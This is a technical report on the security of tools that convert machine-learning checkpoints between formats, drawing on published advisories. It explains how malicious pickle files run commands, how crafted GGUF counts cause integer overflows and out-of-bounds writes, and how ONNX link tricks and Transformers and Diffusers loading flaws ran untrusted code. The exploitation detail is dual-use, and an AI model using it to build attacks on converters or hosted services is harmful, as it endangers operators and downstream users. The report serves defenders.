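# Security of Tools That Convert Machine-Learning Models Between File Formats

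## What conversion tools do and what they take on trust

A trained machine-learning model is stored as one or more files, together called a checkpoint, which hold its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and often some settings. The weights are stored as arrays of numbers called tensors. Each tensor has a name, a number type and a shape, such as a row of 768 or a grid of 2 by 3. Checkpoints come in many file formats, and most programs that run models can read only a few of them. A converter is any script, library or hosted service that reads a model in one format or numerical precision and writes it in another.

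Converters are a security problem because the files they read often come from strangers. A checkpoint contains names, counts and positions that a program must use to find the weights, and in some formats it also contains instructions to run. If the converter uses those values without checking them, a malicious file can give its author control of the machine.

### Why people convert models

People usually convert a model because the program they want to run cannot read the file they have. Developers tend to build and train models in a framework such as PyTorch, but llama.cpp, an open-source program for running language models on ordinary computers, reads a format called GGUF. The ggml project's GGUF specification describes conversion from PyTorch or another framework as the traditional way to produce a GGUF file.

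People also convert models to make them smaller. Quantization rewrites weights in another number format, usually a smaller one, such as 4-bit integers in place of 32-bit numbers. According to the documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool, this shrinks the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 32.1 GB to 4.9 GB, and the 405-billion-parameter version from 1,625 GB to 249 GB. The smaller model also runs faster but loses some accuracy. In the same document's benchmark, the 4-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter model generates about 72 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with about 29 for the 16-bit version.

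Some conversions are done purely for safety. PyTorch has long saved weights with pickle, Python's format for saving objects. The research group EleutherAI warned in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that a pickle file disguised as a model can give an attacker full control of the computer that opens it. Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models, recommends in *Convert weights to safetensors* that users move their pickled weights to its own safetensors format, which cannot hold executable content.

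### The forms a converter takes

The crudest conversion tools are scripts written for a single model. Debian, a Linux distribution, includes one in its copy of llama.cpp. It converts the PyTorch file of a speech model, WavTokenizer, to safetensors, which the main converter can then turn into GGUF. A comment in the script describes it as "LLM-generated and probably very inefficient". The script loads the file in PyTorch's default mode. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyTorch made its restricted mode the default only in version 2.6, so the script is much more dangerous with older versions.

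A library can convert a model during what looks like an ordinary loading call. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows how to load a quantized GGUF file into PyTorch with one extra parameter, which expands the weights to full precision. A quantizer such as llama.cpp's reads a GGUF file and writes a smaller one without using pickle.

A hosted service runs the converter on its own computers for anyone who asks. Hugging Face's Convert Space downloads the pickled weights of a model on the site, converts them and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the model's owner can accept or ignore. Another service on the site, GGUF-my-repo, quantizes models for people who do not want to install anything. tensorvizion, a smaller operator, runs the *Universal Model Weight Converter*, which accepts PyTorch, safetensors, NumPy and HDF5 files. It displays a notice that users should upload only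 checkpoints they trust, but an attacker will ignore the notice and put the operator's computer at risk.

### The file formats

To save a model, a program converts the objects in its memory into a sequence of bytes. Deserialization reverses this by rebuilding the objects from the file's bytes. The formats differ mostly in how much control a file's author has over deserialization.

Kellas and colleagues explain that a **pickle** file is a small program run by an interpreter inside Python. One kind of instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with arguments taken from the file. Legitimate checkpoints need these instructions to rebuild their tensors, but an attacker can use them to import the function that runs operating-system commands. Just loading the file then runs whatever command the attacker chose.

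**Safetensors**, which Hugging Face released in September 2022, holds only tensors and a header. According to Hugging Face, a file starts with eight bytes that give the length of the header, followed by the header itself in JSON (a plain-text notation for labelled values) and then the raw numbers. For each tensor, the header lists a name, a type, a shape, and the positions where its data begin and end. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, the library refuses headers above 100 MB so that a malformed file cannot exhaust the computer's memory.

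**GGUF** followed in August 2023. It packs everything a program needs to run the model into one binary file. The file has two counts at the top, followed by metadata stored as key-value pairs, a description of each tensor, and the data. The metadata can include the model's whole vocabulary and a chat template, written in the templating language Jinja, that lays out the conversation for the model. GGUF has no equivalent of pickle's instruction to call a function, but it is much more complex than safetensors, and programs must do more to read it.

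The deep-learning library Keras stored complete models in **HDF5**, a container format, before it moved to its own archive format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) notes that these complete-model `.h5` files can carry Python code along with the weights, and classes loading them as open to code execution by design. Keras can also save only the weights to an `.h5` file, in which case the user must supply the rest of the model separately.

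**ONNX** (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores a model as its parameters and a graph of operations from a limited, predefined set. Conversion discards the original Python objects, which makes the file portable between languages and removes the obvious place to hide code. Kellas and colleagues mention that some of the permitted operations can be abused in specific settings, though they know of no real attack that used them.

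### One small checkpoint, converted twice

An example checkpoint on Hugging Face's *Safetensors* page has two tensors, a 2-by-2 grid called `embedding` and a 2-by-3 grid called `attention`. At four bytes per number, they occupy 16 and 24 bytes. Suppose the model's author saved them from PyTorch as a pickle file, `pytorch_model.bin`, with the model's settings next to it in `config.json`.

The script behind Hugging Face's conversion service first reads the architecture name from the model's configuration and looks up a class with that name in the Transformers library to find out which tensors duplicate others. It then loads the pickle by following its instructions to import functions, call them with given arguments, and store the results under names such as `embedding`. For this step, the script turns on PyTorch's restricted loader, which permits only a short list of functions. Finally, it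 writes the safetensors file, whose header might place `attention` at bytes 0 to 24 of the data and `embedding` at bytes 24 to 40.

A larger checkpoint is split into several files, with an index that maps each tensor to its file, so the script also reads file paths from the index. It uses each path to download a file and, with the extension changed, to build the output path. A path can contain `../` steps that lead out of the intended folder, so any converter that builds paths this way has to check where they end up.

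Before publishing anything, the script stops if the new file is more than 1% larger than the old one. It also reloads the new file and compares every tensor with the original. These checks are a sensible way to test whether the copy is faithful, but they are useless for detecting a malicious original because the script has already loaded it by then.

The central difficulty is that a tool must read the unsafe file before it can convert it to a safe format. When run locally, Hugging Face's script displays a warning that unpickling is "inherently unsafe" and a suggestion to use the hosted service or another hosted solution if the user does not trust the file. Using a hosted service protects the user but moves the danger to the host's computer, and in 2024 researchers demonstrated a way to hijack Hugging Face's service. Kellas and colleagues also observe that repositories often keep the pickle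 version next to the new one to support older software.

The next conversion, from safetensors to GGUF, involves no pickle, but the converter still reads many parts of the model. llama.cpp's developer guide lists the configuration, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), and the names and data of the tensors. The converter copies the number of layers, the width of the model and other sizes from `config.json` into the GGUF metadata. It renames tensors using a table that maps, for example, `transformer.blocks.{bid}.norm_1` to `blk.{bid}.attn_norm`, where `{bid}` stands for the layer's number. The toy checkpoint would need its own entries in that table. An older version of the llama.cpp converter stops when it encounters a name it cannot map.

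For one family of models, that older version loads the tokenizer with the option `trust_remote_code=True`, which allows Python code from the model's own folder to run. A user could therefore start from a safetensors file with nothing executable in it and still run the model author's code.

Model files can contain wrong metadata even when nobody means harm. When guessing the output precision, a 2024 copy of the llama.cpp converter looks at the first tensor and ignores the number type in `config.json`, "because some finetunes lie", according to a comment in the code. (A finetune is a model that someone has trained further from an existing one.) The comment is presumably about careless metadata, but someone could also falsify the field deliberately, so a converter cannot rely on it in either case.

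If the converter keeps the toy tensors at 32 bits, `attention` fills the first 24 bytes of the GGUF data section. GGUF requires every tensor to start at a multiple of a set alignment, normally 32 bytes, so eight bytes of padding follow and `embedding` starts at offset 32. The file lists the shape of `attention` as 3 by 2 because llama.cpp usually lists dimensions in the opposite order from PyTorch. Every program that later opens this file, including the quantizer, uses these shapes and offsets to decide where to read and how much memory to allocate.

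### When the numbers in the file are wrong

Memory is like a long row of numbered boxes that each hold one byte. While a program runs, it requests blocks of these boxes from a region called the heap, for instance 16 boxes for `embedding`. In C and C++, the main languages of llama.cpp, nothing automatically stops the program from reading or writing past the end of a block, so the programmer has to write the check.

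Suppose the program reserves 16 bytes because the shape is 2 by 2, but then copies 4,000 bytes because another field in the file gives that length. The excess overwrites neighbouring blocks of memory. This is an out-of-bounds write, and if the overwritten data determine what the program does next, a skilled attacker can sometimes use it to run their own code. Reading past the end of a block is harder to notice. The program picks up bytes that belong to something else, perhaps a password or another user's data, and may copy them into its output.

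A safetensors header gives each tensor's size in two ways, as dimensions with a number type and as start and end positions in the data, so a program can easily check that they agree. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* page shows a header entry from OpenAI's GPT-2 language model for a tensor of 768 four-byte numbers, stored from byte 223,154,176 to byte 223,157,248. The difference is 3,072, which is 768 times 4, so the entry is consistent. A GGUF file gives only the starting offset, so the program reading it has to calculate the size from the dimensions and number type, and that calculation can go wrong.

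The size calculation usually goes wrong through integer overflow. A computer stores a whole number in a variable of fixed width, and a result too large for that width wraps round and continues from zero. An unsigned 64-bit variable can hold values up to 2^64 − 1. GGUF stores each dimension in 64 bits, so a file can describe a tensor of 2^32 by 2^32 numbers. The product is 2^64, which wraps round to 0. A program that reserves memory according to that result gets an empty block, and anything it writes there is out of bounds. Version 2 of GGUF widened most counts from 32 to 64 bits to accommodate larger models, but that only raised the value at which the arithmetic wraps.

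Some of the format's rules also leave gaps for the programmer to fill. For example, the alignment must be a multiple of 8, which allows zero. The specification's formula for rounding offsets divides by the alignment, so a reader that accepts zero will probably crash. Errors of this kind do occur in real software. eSecurity Planet's *DEF CON 34* article lists integer overflow and out-of-bounds access among ten recently presented flaws in llama.cpp.

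### Who attacks whom

The attacker supplies the file. On an open model-sharing site, this takes little more than an account, and the attacker needs no prior access to the victim's machine. Digregorio and colleagues also assume a crafted model that compromises whoever loads it, and they take code execution as the attacker's goal. The threat is somewhat broader for converters because their output is passed on to other people.

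The risk depends heavily on who runs the converter. A private user has to find the malicious model and decide to convert it, so the attacker must make it attractive or pass it off as a well-known one. A company may convert models automatically, on a machine with access to its internal network. A hosted service converts models on request, which suits an attacker best because they don't have to persuade anyone and lose little if an attempt fails.

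Code execution is the most valuable result for an attacker, who can use it to achieve most of the others. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious pickle models on Hugging Face that collected details of the victim's system, stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker run commands remotely. Converters often have credentials worth stealing. Hugging Face's script needs an access token, a kind of password for programs, to open its pull request, and the code refers to a dedicated account, SFconvertbot, as the author of such requests.

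An attacker who controls the converter can also alter its output, harming people who download the converted model and may have trouble noticing the change. According to llama.cpp's instructions for checking a converted model against the original, even existing models can show subtle numerical differences that don't harm the text they generate, so a small mismatch doesn't prove tampering. The least serious result of an attack is a crash, which is a nuisance on a laptop but a bigger problem on a service that many people share.

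The standard precaution is a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, such as files, the network and credentials. llama.cpp's security policy recommends one for services that run models from many users, on the grounds that there is no reliable way to detect malicious models. A sandbox limits what an attacker gains from a flaw without fixing it, so it helps little if the upload token is in the sandbox with the converter.

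Programmers can also use a sandbox when processing a single string, such as a chat template. The llama-cpp-python library used to process the chat template from a GGUF file without Jinja's sandboxed mode, so a template could run code on the user's machine. The OSV vulnerability database rates this flaw 9.6 out of 10 in *PYSEC 2026 392*. The library runs models and does not convert them, but a converter that copies a malicious template into its output can expose programs like this one to the same attack.

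### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A security advisory is a public notice of a flaw, usually with an identifier called a CVE. It establishes that particular versions of a program had the flaw, and often which version fixed it, but it rarely shows whether anyone exploited it. A demonstration against a live service also shows that the flaw was reachable in the service's real configuration on the day of the test. Only an incident proves that an attacker exploited the flaw, and a single incident doesn't show how often this happens.

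Scans of public repositories are needed to estimate how common malicious model files are. They count files that match a scanner's definition of suspicious, so they miss malicious files the scanner cannot recognise. Finding a malicious file in a repository also does not show that a converter has been compromised. Controlled tests measure how many known malicious files a defence stops and how many harmless models it wrongly refuses. Their results depend heavily on which malicious files the testers chose, and a real attacker can study the defence before writing a new malicious file.

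## Security advisories on converters that run code or follow paths from the checkpoint

Three mistakes recur in the public advisories on converters. Some converters load a pickle without limiting which functions it can call. Others run text from the checkpoint as Python code, or open any path that the checkpoint gives without checking where it leads. An attacker can exploit any of these without corrupting memory, because the converter itself calls the function, runs the code or opens the file that the attacker chose.

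### Loading a pickle without restrictions

Pickle has to handle objects of any class, including classes newer than pickle itself, so it lets each class define how to rebuild its own objects. A class does this with a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and the arguments to call it with. When Python saves the object, it writes the function's name and arguments into the file, with instructions to import and call the function on loading. The result of the call becomes the restored object.

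In a legitimate checkpoint, the function is harmless. For the toy tensor `embedding`, the file would name PyTorch's function for rebuilding tensors, and the arguments would include the 2-by-2 shape and the location of the 16 bytes. But Python does not check that the function is related to tensors, so it will also call one that runs an attacker's command. Girnus (2025), in *CVE-2025-23298*, stresses that this is a feature of pickle and not a bug. In his demonstration, the command ran before the program had loaded any weights, so inspecting the tensors after loading would be too late to stop it.

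Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a review of the safetensors library, reported that the library's PyTorch conversion utility allowed arbitrary code execution, even though the utility was meant to move people off pickle.

PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising training code, has a converter that follows a longer trail before it reaches the dangerous step. Large models are often trained with DeepSpeed, which splits the training state across many processors and saves it in pieces. Lightning's function `convert_zero_checkpoint_to_fp32_state_dict` joins the pieces into one file of 32-bit weights. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe Deserialization in DeepSpeed utility function when loading the model file* (2025) traces the steps:

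1. The user gives the function a checkpoint folder.
2. The function reads a small file there named `latest`, which contains the name of a subfolder.
3. In the subfolder it finds a file with the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights.
4. A value in that file determines which of two filenames the function opens for the model state.
5. The function passes the model-state file to PyTorch's `torch.load`, which unpickles the data inside.

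An attacker who supplies the folder controls every one of these files. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, scored the flaw 7.8 out of 10. The call in step 5 does not specify whether to use PyTorch's restricted mode, so the same Lightning code can be dangerous with PyTorch versions older than 2.6 and much safer with 2.6 or later.

NVIDIA's Transformers4Rec, a library for building recommendation systems, had the same flaw in the function that restores a model's training state. Girnus works for the Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro, which reported the flaw (CVE-2025-23298) to NVIDIA in May 2025. The advisory came out that August. Girnus warned that an attacker could have gained root privileges, or full control of the machine, and noted that production systems often run such services with elevated rights. NVIDIA replaced the bare call to `torch.load` with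 its own loading function, which rebuilds only objects of approved classes. The flawed function is a loader, not a converter, but the same repair would work in a converter.

By contrast, Hugging Face rejected an earlier report about the Transformers library's scripts for converting original checkpoints of MaskFormer, a model that divides images into labelled regions. According to *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers MaskFormer Model Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2024), Zero Day Initiative reported an unsafe load on 11 September 2024, and the rejection came on 14 October. Zero Day Initiative published the report in November without a fix, as CVE-2024-11393, with a severity score of 8.8.

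Miggo's *CVE-2024-11393* (2024) lists Transformers 4.48.0 as the first patched version and describes the patch as removing conversion scripts from the release wheels, the ready-built packages that most users install. This protects the many people who never needed the scripts, but not someone who copies a script from the source repository and runs it. The scripts there seem to have stayed unrepaired, because huntr's *huggingface / transformers*, a bug-bounty listing, includes new reports from March 2026 about the pickle loading in two MaskFormer converters. These are marked "informative", a status that bounty programmes generally use for reports they do not accept as vulnerabilities.

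The script for X-CLIP, a model that matches videos with text, had a similar but much shorter history. The timeline in Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers X-CLIP Checkpoint Conversion Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2025) starts with a report to a bug-bounty programme on 9 December 2025. The programme rejected the report the next day as out of scope, the vendor closed it as a duplicate, and the advisory appeared on 18 December. OSV's *CVE-2025-14929* lists a pre-release of Transformers 5.0.0 as the affected version.

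Hugging Face has fixed unsafe loading in another of its libraries, PyTorch Image Models, a large collection of image-recognition models. It received a report in February 2026 about how the library loaded checkpoints. Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) came out on 30 July and links to the changes that fixed the flaw in version 1.0.26. Hugging Face may have treated this flaw differently from one in a Transformers conversion script because loading checkpoints is a core function of PyTorch Image Models, whereas the conversion script is a side tool that few people run.

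### Running text from the checkpoint as Python

A restricted pickle loader does not protect a converter that later runs part of the loaded data as code. The Transformers conversion script for SEW, a speech-recognition model, has a function, `convert_config`, that translates the original settings into Hugging Face's format. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), the function executes a string supplied with the checkpoint as Python code without properly validating it.

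A programmer may do this to avoid writing a parser. A Hugging Face copy of the code for WavLM, a related speech model, stores the list of the model's audio-filtering layers as a string and passes it to `eval`, Python's function for evaluating an expression. For example, Python would expand `[(512,10,5)] + [(512,3,2)] * 4` into a list of five layers, where each group of three numbers gives a layer's width, filter length and step. But `eval` also accepts any other expression, including one that reads files or starts a program.

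A restricted loader doesn't block the string because it is ordinary text, and the string would be just as dangerous in a JSON file. The converter has to be fixed so that it reads the string as data. Python's `ast.literal_eval` does this, accepting only plain values such as numbers and lists. It would reject the `* 4` in the example, so the programmer would also need a small parser for addition and repetition, or could write the layer list directly into the script.

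The Zero Day Initiative reported the SEW flaw on 14 October 2025. The vendor rejected the report and closed the case on 12 November, but the advisory doesn't give a reason. The Zero Day Initiative published the advisory on 18 December, while the flaw was still unpatched, together with its advisories on SEW-D (2025) and HuBERT (2025). Those two describe the same flaw in the scripts for two other speech models and have the same timeline.

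Public records from 2026 still list no fix. OSV's *CVE-2025-14926* (2025), which covers SEW, had no fixed version when its maintainers last changed it in August 2026. NVD's *CVE-2025-14928* (2025), the HuBERT record in the US government's vulnerability database, was last updated in June 2026 and links only to the original advisory. PT Security's *PT-2025-52383* also gives no information about a fixed version. On huntr, another report about `eval()` in the SEW script, dated 2 April 2026, was marked "informative". The code was therefore probably still in the repository that spring, and Hugging Face had probably not changed its view.

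OSV lists only Transformers 4.57.0 as affected. This is probably the version the researchers examined, so later versions may also be vulnerable. Hugging Face had begun removing conversion scripts from its packages well before it released 4.57.0. If it kept to that practice, an ordinary installation would not include the SEW script, and a user would have to fetch it from the source code. The flaw would then be less serious for most Transformers users, but not for anyone who converts SEW models.

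### Following a path out of the model's folder

Large ONNX models keep most of their weights in separate files, because the encoding of the main file limits it to about 2 GB. For each tensor stored this way, the main file gives a location, which is a path relative to the model's folder. The ONNX library joins the two and reads the data from there. (HDF5 files can refer to outside data in a similar way.)

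A malicious file can give a location that leads somewhere else, such as to a file of passwords. ONNX's `resolve_external_data_location` function is meant to prevent this. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026), it rejects paths such as empty and absolute ones, but could still be defeated with a symbolic link, a special file that redirects the operating system to another path. The location in the model can be a harmless-looking name like `weights.bin`, with no `../`, while a link of that name points to a private key in the user's home folder.

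ONNX's programmers had tried to exclude symbolic links, and GCVE's *GHSA-3R9X-F23J-GC73* (2026) explains why their check failed. The check used a standard C++ function, `is_regular_file`, to confirm that the path led to an ordinary file. That function follows a symbolic link and examines its target, so a link to an ordinary file passes. If the link points to a private key, the library reads the key as though it were weights, and a converter could copy those bytes into the new model. If a hosted service then publishes the result, the attacker can download the key. The ONNX project fixed the flaw in version 1.21.0, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026).

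A check for symbolic links would still miss a hard link, which is a second name for a stored file and looks like any other file. OSV's *GHSA-cmw6-hcpp-c6jp* describes how a hard link passed all of ONNX's checks, and warns that a single malicious model from a site like Hugging Face could silently steal secrets. This warning seems somewhat overstated, because downloading a file normally creates a new file with its own contents. The attacker would need another way to create the link, such as an archive that recreates links when the victim unpacks it.

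The advisory on symbolic links also suggests a safer way to open the file, which Corgea's *onnx Vulnerable to Path Traversal via Symlink* reproduces. The program opens the model's folder, then opens the data file relative to that folder with an option that makes the operating system refuse a symbolic link. It then checks that the file it has opened is an ordinary file. If it checked the path before opening the file, an attacker could swap the file in between.

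The option covers only the last part of the path, so a converter would still follow a symbolic link in place of a subfolder, or a `../` to a parent folder. The option also treats a hard link as an ordinary file. A converter would therefore need to combine this method with other checks.

ONNX had a similar problem when writing files. OSV's *CVE-2026-49114* (August 2026) describes a flaw in the function that saves weights to external files. An attacker who could already write to the output folder could plant a symbolic link there, and the victim's program would add its data to whatever file the link pointed to. The record's example is the file that lists which keys may log in to the computer. The attack requires prior access to the machine, or at least to a shared folder, so it poses little risk to a private user but more to a server that runs conversions for several people in shared folders.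 Version 1.21.0 fixed this flaw too.

The same release fixed a flaw in how ONNX reads the labels attached to external data. These labels should be a few fixed words, such as `location` and `length`. According to the security company Intruder, ONNX copied every label in the file onto a Python object without checking it, so a malicious model could overwrite the object's internal properties. The flaw's severity score of 8.6 mainly reflects its potential to make the program crash or hang.

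### Flaws that converters inherit from libraries

Many converters are short scripts that leave the difficult work to libraries such as ONNX, Transformers or Diffusers (Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio). If a library function that the converter calls has a flaw, an attacker can exploit it with a malicious model, even if the converter's own code is carefully written.

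In the clearest examples from 2026, a model's own Python code could run without the caller's consent. Transformers and Diffusers are supposed to run that code only if the caller sets `trust_remote_code=True`. In several versions of both libraries, a converter that left the option off could still run a stranger's code when it opened their model.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traces a group of flaws in Diffusers to one design decision. The library checked for custom code while downloading a model, but loaded the code in a later step that determined separately which file to use. An attacker could bypass the check by making the two steps reach different results.

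In CVE-2026-44827, if the caller did not name any custom code, the loading step inserted Python's empty value, `None`, into a filename and looked for `None.py`. The earlier check did not look for that file, so a model that included it could run code without permission. The attacker could also make the file return a working model, so the user would see nothing unusual.

Another flaw, CVE-2026-45804, depended on timing. Diffusers downloaded and checked the model's settings, then downloaded the rest in a second request. If the model's owner changed the settings between the two requests, the library would run code it had never checked. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds in the researchers' tests, and an attack would fail if the user already had the files. But the owner of a popular model could repeatedly make the change and quickly undo it until some downloads fell into the gap. In three related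 flaws, which involved code from a second repository or models already on the user's disk, the library checked the wrong place or did not run the check.

Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, reported the first two flaws in March 2026. Diffusers 0.38.0, which Hugging Face released on 30 April, moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. This is a better design because every route to running custom code passes that point. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zafran also found a parallel flaw in Transformers. After the user approves a model's code, Transformers may fetch a newer version and run it with only a printed warning. A converter can avoid this by requesting one exact revision of the model.

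Transformers also had a flaw that an attacker could exploit without careful timing or the user's approval. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains that the library copied every field in a model's `config.json` onto an internal object, much as ONNX did with its labels. One internal field selected the code for attention, the operation by which a language model relates words to each other. If the field held the name of a repository on Hugging Face, the library would download the Python package there and run it, even with `trust_remote_code` off. The library removed this field when saving a model, but when loading one it cleaned only a public setting with a similar name.

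That flaw, CVE-2026-4372, affected Transformers from version 4.56.0 until version 5.3.0 fixed it on 4 March 2026. Attackers could exploit it only if the user had also installed the optional `kernels` package. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly Transformers installations, according to Pluto Security. Converter maintainers therefore have to update the libraries they use as well as their own code, which is easy to forget when a script still works.

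The same kind of error can also have minor consequences. From version 4.57.0 to 5.16.1, Transformers saved one type of custom code to the user's disk before asking for permission to run it. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, warned in September 2026 that the library might later run the saved file while loading a trusted model. Hugging Face fixed the order in version 5.17.0 but disputed the warning. The library still asked before running the code, and each saved file's path identifies the exact revision it came from, so the library could not load one model's code in place of another's. Hugging Face scored the flaw 4.3, while the US government scored it 7.8. On the evidence in the note, Hugging Face's score seems more accurate, because saving the file does little harm if nobody runs it.

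### The objection that the user chose the file

Whether a converter has a security flaw is debatable if its user has to choose a malicious file and convert it. Hugging Face warns in its security policy for Transformers that downloading files uploaded by others is risky. Between March and May 2026, huntr listed many reports about unsafe loading in conversion scripts, including one that covered 27 scripts. Every report was marked as informative or as a duplicate, or was closed by the person who submitted it.

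This position has some merit. A developer typically writes a conversion script once, to bring a particular research group's model into the library, and then runs it on that group's own files. Using the script this way carries little risk, and the maintainers learn nothing new about pickle from reports about dozens of such scripts.

Other organisations have not agreed on how to treat these flaws. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-11393* states that the software company does not consider the MaskFormer flaw a vulnerability for its products. Its *CVE-2025-14926* rates the SEW flaw "important", with a score of 8.8, while acknowledging that an attacker must first persuade someone to convert the file. Red Hat advises users to convert only files from trusted sources or to work in a sandbox. The official CVE record scores the same flaw 7.8. The scores differ only because Red Hat treats the attack as one over a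 network and the CVE record treats it as local.

The objection is weak when the user has no reason to expect code to run. People who know that pickle is dangerous may still assume that a script only reads the settings in a checkpoint, and nothing about `convert_config` indicates otherwise. The objection fails for the consent flaws, because the library ran the model's code even though the user had refused it by leaving `trust_remote_code` off.

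It also assumes that whoever chooses the file bears the risk, which is not true of a hosted service and may not be true of a company that converts models automatically. For these operators, a flaw in a conversion script is an ordinary vulnerability that an outsider can reach, regardless of what the script's maintainers intended.

### Evidence of actual attacks

In several of these cases, the vendor patched the flaw, which confirms that it existed. The reports that Hugging Face rejected are probably also correct about what the code does, since the disagreement seems to be over who is responsible for the danger.

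None of the advisories documents an attack on a converter. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) includes a rating by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which listed exploitation of the Diffusers timing flaw as "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a working demonstration existed but not that anyone had used one against a victim. Miggo's record for the MaskFormer flaw, last updated in February 2025, shows that the flaw was not on CISA's list of vulnerabilities with known exploitation. The record gives the flaw an EPSS score, a statistical estimate of the chance of exploitation in the next 30 days, of just under 1%.

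The lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that there were none. A person who runs a conversion script on a laptop is unlikely to keep detailed logs, and in Pluto Security's demonstration the model loaded normally after the hostile code had run.

Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable Transformers versions in the roughly six months before the fix. The optional `kernels` package, which the attack also required, had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. The smaller number is a better guide to how many installations were exposed, although one computer can account for many downloads. Neither number measures how many people opened a malicious model.

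## Security advisories on memory errors in GGUF readers

GGUF has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker who supplies a GGUF file usually has to exploit a mistake in how a program handles the file's numbers. Researchers reported such mistakes in llama.cpp's GGUF reader in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The developers fixed the first group within a week, but when they fixed a 2025 flaw, they missed a similar calculation a few lines down.

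### The fields of a GGUF file

A GGUF file starts with 24 bytes: the letters `GGUF`, a 4-byte version number and two 8-byte counts. The metadata, tensor descriptions and weights follow. The table lists the fields that most affect memory safety. Their sizes come from the format's specification, Debian's *gguf.md*.

| Field | Size in the file | What a simple reader does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of metadata entries | 8 bytes | Reserves a record for each entry, then runs a loop once per entry |
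| Number of tensors | 8 bytes | Reserves a record for each tensor, then runs a loop once per tensor |
| String (a key, a text value or a tensor's name) | 8-byte length, then the text | Reserves a block of that length and copies the text into it |
| Array | 4-byte element type, 8-byte count, then the elements | Multiplies the count by the element size, reserves that much memory, then runs a loop once per element |
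| Number of dimensions | 4 bytes | Runs a loop once per dimension |
| Each dimension | 8 bytes | Multiplies the dimensions together to find the tensor's size |
| Number type | 4 bytes | Looks up how many bytes each weight takes |
| Offset | 8 bytes | Adds it to the start of the data to find the tensor |
| Alignment | 4 bytes, in the metadata | Rounds sizes and positions up to a multiple of it |

The GGUF specification limits a tensor to four dimensions and its name to 64 bytes. Anyone can write a file that exceeds these limits, so the limits protect a reader only if the reader enforces them.

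In the toy checkpoint, each tensor description takes 49 bytes: 8 for the length of the name, 9 for the name, 4 for the number of dimensions, 16 for the two dimensions, 4 for the number type and 8 for the offset. If the file had no metadata, the header and both descriptions would take 122 bytes. The writer would add 6 bytes of padding, and the weights would start at byte 128. An attacker can change any of these numbers with an ordinary file editor.

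### The tools that share the reader

llama.cpp's C++ tools read GGUF files through a function called `gguf_init_from_file`. The calling program can request just the metadata and tensor descriptions, or the weights as well. Its choice determines which of the flaws it is exposed to.

The tool that splits and merges GGUF files calls this function directly. In Debian's *gguf-split.cpp*, the tool requests only the metadata and then copies the weights itself.

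The quantizer opens the model through llama.cpp's general model loader, which Hugging Face's *llama-quant.cpp* includes in the quantizer's core code. A crash trace in *CVE-2024-21825*, an advisory from Cisco's security research group Talos, shows that the loader calls the shared reader.

The quantizer can also take an importance matrix, an optional file of measurements that helps it preserve the most important weights. Debian's *quantize.cpp* passes this file straight to the shared reader and requests both data and metadata. A user who trusts the model but gets the importance matrix from a stranger is therefore also exposed.

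llama.cpp's Python tools have a separate reader, `gguf_reader.py`, so a fix to the C++ function does not protect them. The script that converts safetensors to GGUF mostly writes GGUF files, so flaws in reading them matter less there.

### How a huge count produces a tiny block

In early 2024, llama.cpp's reader kept a 16-byte record for each string in a metadata array, such as the model's vocabulary. It multiplied the number of strings by 16 and requested a block of memory of that size.

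If the file gives the count as 2^60 + 1, the calculation is:

16 × (2^60 + 1) = 2^64 + 16

In a 64-bit variable, this wraps round to 16. The program gets a block with room for one record, but the loop still uses the original count. It writes the first record inside the block and the second past the end, then continues through neighbouring memory.

The loop stops when the file runs out of data, long before 2^60 repetitions, so an attacker can set the length of the overflow by choosing how many strings to include.

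Two checks prevent it:

1. **A limit before multiplying.** The reader divides the largest 64-bit value by 16, which gives 2^60 − 1 after rounding down, and refuses any larger count. Division cannot overflow, so this check is reliable.
2. **A comparison with the bytes left in the file.** Each string takes at least 8 bytes in the file, for its length. If 1,000,000 bytes are left, the file cannot contain more than 125,000 strings, and the reader can refuse a larger count before reserving any memory.

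The second check is much stricter, but the first is still needed because the second also involves a multiplication that can overflow. If the count were 2^61 + 1, the strings would appear to need only 8 bytes of the file.

A copy of the reader on Hugging Face from April 2026 makes both checks and limits every array to 2^30 elements. It no longer reserves memory for metadata entries and tensors based on the count. Instead, it adds each record to a list after reading it, so a false count only makes a later read fail.

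### The 2024 reports

Talos and the data company Databricks found the early flaws independently. Archibald's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* describes six that Databricks reported on 23 January 2024. Talos first contacted the developers on 29 January, the day they merged their fixes, and found that those fixes also covered the flaws in its reports.

Four of the six flaws that Databricks reported were variations on the example above. In each, the reader multiplied the number of metadata entries, tensors, array elements or strings by a record size without checking the result. Talos also reported the flaw involving tensors, in which each record took 88 bytes.

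The fifth flaw was an integer overflow in the code that read strings. The program reserved one byte more than the length given in the file, so a length of 2^64 − 1 wrapped around to zero. The program then got the smallest block available and copied text into it using the original length. In the sixth flaw, the reader used an array's type code as an index into a table of sizes without checking that the index was within the table. An out-of-range code could make it read an unrelated number from memory and use that as the element size.

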